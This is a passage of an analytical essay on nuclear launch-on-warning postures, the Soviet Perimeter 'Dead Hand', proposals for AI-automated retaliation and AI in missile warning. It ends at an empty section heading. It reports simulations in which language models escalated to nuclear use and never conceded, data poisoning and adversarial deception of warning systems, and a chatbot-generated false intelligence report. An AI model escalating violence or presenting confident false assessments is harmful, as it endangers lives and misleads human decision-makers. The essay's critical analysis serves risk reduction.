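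Moving submarines away from each other's coasts helps most in a crisis. If both countries did it, the crisis-only risk would fall to a tenth. But part of this benefit may already exist. Podvig reported in 2006 that Russia had no submarines close to the American coast and that missiles from its submarines would take about 25 minutes to arrive. If that is still true, most of the remaining reduction depends on American submarines staying away from Russia. The United States would give up the ability to strike quickly from nearby waters, and its submarines would have fewer places to hide. Proving where they were could also make them easier to find.

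Riding out an attack would prevent nearly all launches caused by false alarms, although a terrorist bomb could still mislead a country. The country would lose the silo missiles that the attack destroyed (about 195 to 298 in Montoya and Kemp's simulations) and would depend on surviving leaders and communications. Ford therefore recommends stronger command links and missile defences, so that leaders can wait without having to launch early. He would keep the option to launch early, which avoids a race to put missiles back on alert, but a frightened leader could still use that option.

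The United States keeps most of its deployed warheads at sea, so strengthening its command links and planning to ride out an attack appears to reduce risk the most for the smallest loss of retaliatory power. Russia would give up more by waiting, especially if it doubted that its mobile missiles and submarines would survive.

### Postures in 2025 and 2026

The United States appears to have kept the option to launch on warning. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that in March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the administration would not conduct a formal posture review and called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good". The 2018 review, which set out that policy, also retained prompt launch, but Colby was not speaking specifically about launch on warning.

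Colby is leading a less formal strategy review that could weaken the case for the option. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites a news report that he wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible. Retaliation would then need to cover fewer targets. He has also called regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). A surprise mass strike is the main threat that prompt launch is supposed to deter.

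Russia does not disclose how far it relies on launch on warning. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits nuclear use when Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for it or its allies. This allows a launch before impact but does not require one.

China is still developing its version, early warning counterstrike. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In December 2024, Chinese forces practised launching several long-range missiles in quick succession, and they have probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for early warning counterstrike. Russia is also helping China with its warning system, which President Putin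 designated an area of cooperation in 2019, according to the Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026).

American officials see a change in China's policy as well as its equipment. In April 2026, written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2026) described China as moving towards a launch-on-warning posture. That month The Washington Times (2026) reported a US intelligence assessment that China was keeping nuclear missiles at higher readiness than in the past.

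But a missile in a silo does not necessarily carry a nuclear warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them away from their launchers. In notes to the accompanying table, Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. China may have made as many as 160 warheads for the new silos, but if they are in storage, most of its silo missiles could not take part in a launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that President Xi would normally hand warheads to the military after his purge of senior officers.

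The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) likewise cautions that uncertainty has led some American officials to assume the worst, including that China has abandoned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China still affirms that promise. Launching on a correct warning could arguably keep it, since the enemy would have launched first, but launching on a false alarm would break it.

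Storing warheads apart from missiles currently protects China from a quick mistaken launch, even if its warning system gives a false alarm. If China began to keep warheads on its silo missiles in peacetime, it would lose that protection while its warning satellites were still fairly new. Podvig's concern that upgrades can lead people to trust a warning system too much would then apply to China as well.

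## How automatic retaliation changes an adversary's behaviour

Automating a government's response may change the rate of attack, *a* in the total-risk formula, because other countries adjust to its launch posture. The rate could fall, because an enemy could no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it. It could also rise, if the enemy feared the machine enough to strike first or if the machine's mistakes started wars. Deterrence can remove only the attack risk that already exists, but a rise has no similar limit.

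### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union is the only country known to have developed automated nuclear retaliation. Its system had the technical name Perimeter, though some called it Mertvaya Ruka, or Dead Hand. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped to build it. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* reproduces Thompson's description of how it worked:

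1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it lies nearly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find one, the system checks for a working link to the war room of the General Staff. If a link remains, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because officials who could order a counterattack are presumably still alive.
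4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to people on duty in a protected bunker.

According to Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers in that bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all the remaining missiles. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* adds that the rockets would broadcast launch codes from thirty miles up and that the system entered service in 1985.

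These conditions exclude most of the false alarms on record. Sunlight on clouds, a faulty chip and a research rocket all led to reports of missiles in flight, but there was no explosion in any of these cases. But the conditions are less independent than they seem, because one terrorist bomb in Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff. The officers could still refuse to launch, but they would be underground and out of contact, with little evidence beyond what the system had already used.

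### What is documented and what is disputed

Sources disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified the launches as an exercise of a secret system that could fire thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action. The day after Blair's piece was published, The Independent reported that other specialists thought this unlikely but not impossible.

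A month before Blair's article appeared, Viktor Surikov, one of the system's designers, had given an American interviewer a different account. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises the interview. Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, said his team designed a trigger in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. By his account, the institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized".

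In interviews in the same collection, Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry, gives a version closer to Blair's. The blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises him as saying that the sensors would launch the command missile once the centre had unblocked the system. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* supports Surikov. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system in the early 1980s, but deployed one that left the decision to a few duty officers deep underground.

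Surikov's and Hoffman's accounts are consistent. The Soviet Union apparently built the command rockets, rejected the automatic trigger and kept a crew. Surikov knew the design firsthand, although the record of his account is a summary from notes. If he was right, Perimeter had a human check, so it was not an automatic response in the sense used here, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine.

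Russia may still operate Perimeter, its Soviet-era nuclear retaliation system. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces said the system was on "combat duty", and in 2018 a former commander said it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Both officers had an interest in making enemies believe the system still worked.

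### How a backup could make waiting easier

*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson on why the Soviet Union kept its deterrent secret, even though a threat cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. He says Soviet officials were secretive by habit and worried that the United States might disable the system, but that they had also built it "to deter themselves".

A leader who receives an uncertain warning, and expects to die if the attack is real, has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter, the leader could switch on the backup and wait. The officers in the bunker could retaliate if the attack was real, and nothing would happen if the warning was false, because no warheads would land. Yarynich told Thompson that the system was meant "to avoid a tragic mistake".

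Surikov's interview suggests that Soviet leaders were under pressure to act early. He said that knowledgeable leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively, so the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, with launching under attack as a much less attractive fallback. He doubted the missiles and launch equipment as well as the communications, and Perimeter could help only with the communications.

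In the worked example, a country with a human check launches by mistake once in 200 years. If having a backup led its leaders to wait out every alarm, total risk would fall as long as the backup launched by mistake less than once in 200 years. If the leaders waited only half the time, the limit would be once in 400 years. A system that acts only after it detects explosions might meet either standard, which makes this kind of backup the best case for automating part of nuclear retaliation.

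The benefit depends on leaders waiting rather than launching on a warning, and there is little evidence on whether they would. When Russian radar detected the Norwegian research rocket in 1995, Perimeter had reportedly been in service for ten years, and Yeltsin still opened his nuclear briefcase. He did not launch, but nobody has shown that Perimeter was the reason.

### The proposal for an American system

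Under the best-known American proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct it. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed this in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, arguing that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time a president has to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They cite an estimate of six minutes from launch to impact for a hypersonic cruise missile, compared with about 30 for a land-based ballistic missile.

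Lowther and McGiffin stress that their proposed system would be more than a dead man's switch, because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Unlike Perimeter, which gives leaders a reason to wait, it would automate launch on warning. It could launch before any explosion, so a false report of missiles could be enough to trigger it.

Lowther and McGiffin also describe three other options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could place weapons close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. They acknowledge that AI has failed often and that it cannot practise nuclear war repeatedly, the way a program can practise Go.

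O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the premise. A hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so the president would get more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could threaten ports, but it could hardly reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been one for decades. O'Brien concedes that glide vehicles are harder to track, so a president might learn of the launch early but wait longer for radars to show where the weapons were going. Some of Lowther and McGiffin's concern therefore remains.

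O'Brien's second objection is that an enemy would try to corrupt the evidence. It could feed false data to American sensors before a war, then destroy the sensors and the links between them once fighting began. A machine that treated missing data as a sign of attack could launch by mistake, while one that ignored it might fail in the situation it was built for. AI has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens doubts about the software of that time, but better software cannot recover data that a destroyed sensor never sent. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist quoted by Field, adds that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so designers would have to train the system entirely on simulations.

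Lowther (2019) replied to critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that they had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of four options. Lowther also argued that it was unfair to demand perfection from a machine when people make mistakes too. Comparing the machine with people is right but, as the worked example showed, automation would lower total risk only if the machine dismissed false alarms almost as reliably as people do. Lowther and McGiffin nevertheless renewed their call in March 2024, again in *War on the Rocks*.

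Even if an enemy did doubt that the United States could retaliate, other measures could remove that doubt. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine commanders to open if the government has fallen, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Each would make it harder to prevent retaliation by killing the president, without the risk of a machine responding to a false alarm. The deterrent value of automation is therefore only what it adds to these measures, and Horowitz thinks the government is already confident that its forces could strike back.

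### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Deterring a nuclear attack is the easiest use of a nuclear threat, because an attacker can readily believe that its victim would retaliate. Threats over smaller stakes are harder to believe, since using nuclear weapons against another nuclear power invites destruction. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance" as a way round this problem. A leader who would never start a nuclear war on purpose can still make one more likely, so that the opponent must either back down or share the danger.

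Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell Schelling's example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move towards the edge, where an accidental slip is more likely, until the other gives in. Schelling described nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking".

An automatic launch system commits a leader to carrying out a threat even if doing so has become suicidal. Drivers can make a similar commitment in a game of chicken, where two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to, but if both throw away their wheels, they crash.

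By this logic, the danger of a mistaken launch can be useful to a government, because an opponent may back down partly for fear that the machine will go wrong. The government could therefore knowingly choose a system that raises total risk, since it would gain the concessions while sharing the danger with other countries.

### Experiments with automated threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin keeps control of the launch decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch as soon as Russian sensors detect the NATO action. Participants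 in both versions learn that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order. In the automated version, they learn it has also confirmed that the system is on.

The experiment used two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament. Each member of the public read one version, but the MPs read both, in random order, because there were few of them. The second and third studies dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The table shows the effect of an automated threat compared with one under Putin's control.

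| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
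| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher: support for defying the threat about 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The results are inconsistent. In the second study, the public found the automated threat more credible but was not significantly more willing to back down, while the MPs were more willing to back down although they did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, an unprecedented machine may have given them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Neither explanation has been tested, and a nine-point difference among 117 MPs amounts to about ten of them.

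Automated threats could also provoke the target into arming itself, but explicit threats under human control may have the same effect. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz report that explicit nuclear threats raised public support for a significant increase in military spending, whether or not a machine would carry them out, compared with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly raise support beyond the level produced by an explicit threat under Putin's control. The increase therefore seems to have come from the explicitness of the threat rather than from automation. The MPs did not answer the question about military spending.

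A more effective threat can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose that when Putin controls the launch, NATO defies his threat half the time and he then launches in 39% of cases, which is about the MPs' estimate. The chance of a Russian strike is about 19%. If automation cut the chance of defiance by nine points, to 41%, but the machine always launched when defied, the chance of a strike would rise to 41%. Automation would reduce the chance of a strike only if the machine launched less than about 47% of the time when defied, which would make it a poor commitment device. These figures assume that a change in MPs' opinions would mean the same change in NATO's decisions, and they leave out launches caused by false alarms.

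The experiments are also weak evidence that automation would deter a first strike. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as a fundamentally defensive system, meant to guarantee retaliation after an American attack, but in the experiments' scenario Russia uses automation to protect a conquest. Few people would otherwise believe a threat made for that purpose, so automation can make it much more credible. The threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already credible, so automation could add much less, except perhaps for a country whose leaders and communications an enemy could destroy in a single attack.

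### One country's mistake is another country's attack

When one country launches because of a false alarm, the country it hits suffers a real attack. The rate of attack on each country therefore includes the other's mistaken launches, which is the most direct way automation raises *a*.

Suppose two countries both have the figures from the worked example, and the rate of 0.001 attacks a year covers only deliberate ones. With a human check, each country launches by mistake 0.005 times a year, so each faces 0.006 attacks a year, five-sixths of them accidental. If one country automates its response, its mistaken launches rise to 0.5 a year, and the other country faces 0.501 attacks a year.

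If the second country responded by building its own machine, it would prevent only 0.501 × 0.19 × *B*, or about 0.095*B*, of expected loss a year, but add 0.495*H* through the machine's mistakes. If *H* equals *B*, the added loss is about five times the loss prevented, so automating would raise total risk even against an opponent that launched by mistake every two years. It would also make the first country's mistakes more dangerous to itself, since the second would retaliate against 99% of them instead of 80%.

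If *u* and *v* are the two countries' yearly chances of a mistaken launch, and the two systems fail independently, the chance of at least one such launch in a year is:

1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)

With human checks, *u* and *v* are each about 0.5%, so the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 1% a year, or 39% over 50 years. With automatic systems, each country has a 39% chance of a mistaken launch every year, and the yearly chance of at least one is 63%.

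### Alerts that provoke alerts

If each country's sensors watched the other's forces, the two systems would not be independent. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* describes American and Soviet forces as a single, tightly coupled system, in which a small disturbance in one part can quickly grow as it spreads. Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, accepts that checks and backups had made a single fault in peacetime less likely to cause a war than 25 years earlier. The danger he describes comes from several events close together during a crisis, when an alert has already removed some of the checks.

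In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the bombers, to show the Soviet Union that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon withdrew. The exchange ended well because Soviet leaders treated the American move as a message. In a crisis, they might have taken it as preparation for an attack.

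Bracken compares such a sequence with the mobilisations of 1914. The armies' plans worked as intended, but each country's precautions led its neighbours to take more of their own.

Software can add to an adversary's suspicions. From 1981, the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

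A simple calculation shows how coupling raises the risk. Suppose each serious false alarm in one country leads it to ready its forces, and that this causes a serious false alarm in the other country with probability *c*. The second alarm can cause a third in the first country, and so on. One original alarm then produces, on average, this many alarms in all:

1 + *c* + *c*² + … = 1 / (1 − *c*)

Coupling adds only 11% to the number of alarms if *c* is 0.1, but doubles it if *c* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if *c* is 0.9. If human checks still stopped 99% of alarms, doubling the number of alarms would raise the chance of at least one mistaken launch from about 1% to 2% a year. In peacetime *c* may be close to zero, since American officials saw no Soviet reaction when US bomber crews started their engines in June 1980, but nobody has measured it in a crisis.

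Coupling between the two countries' systems raises the risk here because it creates additional alarms. If a shared cause only made the countries' existing mistakes coincide, both would be more likely to launch together, but the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be lower than the formula for independent systems gives.

Automating the early steps of an alert, such as dispersing bombers, could raise *c* even if people still controlled the weapons, because it would remove the pause in which an officer might recognise the other side's move as a precaution. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a country could not undo a nuclear strike.

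### Striking first out of fear

A country that expects an attack may decide to strike first. If it considers only its own losses, striking first makes sense when the chance that the other side is about to launch exceeds the share of the damage it would still suffer after striking first. For example, if a first strike would spare it 80% of the damage, striking first makes sense when that chance is above 20%.

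Surikov's interview shows why this worried both sides during the Cold War. He insisted that the American strategy was to strike first in a crisis, because American analysts had found that striking first would greatly reduce damage to the United States. His interviewer, John Hines, acknowledged that the United States had done such analysis. Surikov then described the Soviet posture similarly.

Automatic retaliation can make an adversary more or less tempted to strike first. A backup like Perimeter raises the share of the damage that the adversary would still suffer after striking first, because killing the other side's leaders no longer prevents retaliation. This reduces the temptation if the adversary knows about the backup and cannot disable it. A machine that launches on warning has the same effect, but it may also launch by mistake, which raises the chance that the adversary will be attacked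 if it waits.

In the worked example, an automatic system has about a 3% chance of launching by mistake during a three-week crisis. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, that chance would rise to 25%. For a country that kept a human check and still dismissed 99% of its alarms, it would be 0.3%. At a 25% risk, an opponent that could avoid more than three-quarters of the damage by striking first would have reason to do so, even if it was certain that the other government did not want war.

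An opponent might also try to disable the automated retaliation system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Some players were therefore willing to combine the cyber exploit with a nuclear attack, but without a comparison with groups that lacked the ability, the figure does not show how many attacks the weakness caused.

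Lowther and McGiffin write in their list of options that if the United States no longer had time to respond to an attack, striking first might be the only policy that could save American lives. Russian or Chinese planners who feared an American machine that could launch within minutes could likewise conclude that striking first might be the only way to save their own people.

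## AI in nuclear warning and missile defence

Governments can use AI to launch faster, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, or to check a warning more thoroughly before anyone responds. Better checking lowers total risk if it reduces the number of false alarms (*f*) or the chance that people act on them (*q*). Replacing people with AI lowers total risk only if AI dismisses false alarms almost as reliably as people do, and the evidence needed to show this barely exists.

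### Sorting signals and gaining time

Most missile-warning alarms have harmless causes, and AI could help operators recognise those causes. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives several examples. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could better compare a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

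Fault-detection software might have caught the false alarm of June 1980, because the number of missiles on the screens did not build up as it would in a real attack. But the faulty chip was in a computer that relayed NORAD's results, so software that examined only the sensors would have missed it.

AI could also give leaders more time by processing data faster, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, 40% of American alarms about submarine-launched missiles take longer to resolve than leaders have to decide. That share would fall to 16% if AI halved the average time people take to resolve an alarm. Russia would gain nothing from faster checking alone, because in the model it has no time to decide about such a missile.

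Fewer false alarms would mean fewer mistaken launches, unless people came to trust the improved system too readily, as Podvig feared.

Good AI support also weakens the case for removing people. Suppose AI support helped people respond to 95% of real attacks instead of 80%. A fully automatic system that responds to 99% would then improve on them by only four percentage points instead of 19. With everything else unchanged, automation would cause about 12,000 times as much loss as it prevented, up from 2,600 times.

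### Too few attacks to learn from

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. Countries test missiles every year, so there are plenty of launches to learn from, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack. AI can therefore learn to recognise a missile much more easily than the start of a nuclear war.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a system may do well in simulations but poorly in real operations. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key safety problem. In a crisis, forces disperse, exercises multiply and countries may jam each other's sensors. A system trained in peacetime could mistake these unfamiliar patterns for an attack, or miss a real attack among them.

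People lack experience of nuclear attacks too, but Petrov could still reason that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Current AI systems can also reason about unfamiliar situations, unlike the rule-based software that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, considered too inflexible for novel events. The remaining difficulty is finding out how often the AI systems' reasoning would be wrong.

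### Deception and shared errors

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe two ways an enemy could make AI fail. The enemy could feed a neural network data designed to make it misidentify an object with high confidence, or corrupt the data it learns from, which is known as data poisoning. Mennesson and Harjani add that poisoned training data could make a warning system ignore particular threats, and that people might not notice until a crisis.

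Deception can increase false alarms or missed threats. A system's error rate on ordinary signals does not show how it would perform against an opponent who searches for its weaknesses. That opponent would need only one weakness that allowed a convincing fake attack.

Similar AI systems can also share errors. Suppose one system interprets satellite data, another interprets radar data, and each mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event only once in a million harmless events. But if 1% of each system's errors have a common source, such as the same training data, these joint errors will be about 11 times as frequent. The two-sensor rule would then lose much of its value, even though the sensors work on different physical principles, because similar software interprets their data.

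### What testing could prove

If a system has an error rate *e*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without an error is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in 1,000, a system has to complete at least 2,995 trials without an error. A system with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have no more than a 5% chance of doing so. For any small error rate, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

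The table applies this to nuclear warning. Its first row uses the break-even limit from the worked example, and its last column assumes that Threat Assessment Conferences continue at their 1977–1983 rate.

| What the test should show | Trials needed without a failure | Time to collect them from real events |
|---|---|---|
| The system responds to fewer than 1.04% of serious false alarms | 287 | About 335 years |
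| It responds to fewer than one in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 3,500 years |
| It recognises at least 99% of real attacks | 299 | Unknown, since none has occurred |

Even a good system could fail this test. One that responded to 0.5% of false alarms, about half the limit, would have only a 24% chance of completing 287 trials without an error.

Less serious alarms are far more common. NORAD held 999 Missile Display Conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983. If the data survive, engineers could test an AI system on all of them, and a perfect result would suggest an error rate below about 0.3%. But many of those alarms came from test missiles flying in harmless directions, so success with them would not show that the system could handle a realistic exercise scenario or a faulty chip.

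The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the system would operate. If a three-week crisis occurs once in 50 years, only three or four of 3,000 alarms spread evenly over time would fall in a crisis. A system that misjudged about a third of crisis alarms would still have a 20% chance of judging all four correctly.

Engineers could simulate thousands of crises instead, but the simulations would include only the causes of false alarms they had thought of. In 1960, nobody had considered that a radar might detect the moon. Engineers would also have to repeat the tests whenever they retrained the system, because the new version could make different errors.

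The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, accepts that the old approach to testing may not work for AI. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes regular, independent reviews of how accidents or unauthorised use could happen. Such reviews could find weaknesses, but they could not show that a system's error rate was low enough to justify removing the human check.

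### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are more likely to advise leaders than to interpret sensor data. Two experiments from 2026 tested how they behave in imaginary nuclear crises.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and players did not have to act as announced. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent an accident, and only the player whose action was replaced was told it was unintended.

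| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, though a losing model might reduce its violence.

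In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This matters for nuclear warning, where decisions have to be quick. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. The deadlines were also for winning a contest, such as one over territory, rather than for responding to missiles in flight.

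*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole crises. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of three options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

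The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers about escalation. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The two experiments seem to conflict on how readily models use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is far below the 64% to 86% in Payne's games, so competition with a hostile opponent, or some other feature of the games, probably made the models more aggressive. The experiments also used mostly different models.

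Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked such a question once would not know that the model might answer differently if asked again.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, so consistency did not guarantee restraint. Asking several models for a second opinion might not help much, because they can have the same tendencies. For example, seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

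Neither experiment measured how well a model can tell a false alarm from a real attack, so neither estimates *q*. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. Newer models may behave differently. The results are a reason to test an AI adviser repeatedly under pressure, but they do not show that it would be more likely than a person to recommend a mistaken launch.

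### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI has already contributed to a false alarm in a military operation, according to CNN. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

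Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what four people familiar with the episode told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the mistake look reliable.

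The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command responded to its questions.

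In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a column in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) goes further and argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. One of CNN's sources said that it "almost started a war", but the published accounts do not mention nuclear forces being put on alert or describe how China would have responded. In these accounts, AI produced and wrote up the false assessment, and people decided to prepare the interception and then called it off.

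A similar error could be more dangerous in nuclear warning if strategic intelligence can replace one of the sensors, as Blair described. An AI-written report that wrongly pointed to war could seem to confirm a false alarm from a single sensor. The ship case ended well because officials had time to check what the report was based on, but a president with a few minutes to decide might not have that time.

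### How AI can influence a leader's choice

Accurate information can also lead to a bad decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) discuss "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a war with Iran. The United States could continue a winnable ground war or end it sooner, without further American troop deaths, by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city.

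Of the participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill two million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike seemed moderate by comparison.

Software that recommends responses can influence a president's decision through its choice of which options to show, even if every casualty estimate is correct and the president has full authority. Staff who prepare war plans have the same influence, but AI could produce new options and supporting reports faster than anyone could examine them. Slovic and Lin therefore want institutions to protect leaders from their own worst impulses when AI adds to the pressure to act.

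AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. This is compatible with Slovic and Lin's concern that people could start one after AI has changed what they know or which options they think they have. In the formula, AI's influence would raise *q* for the human check even though people would still make the final decision.

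### Missile defence and space launches

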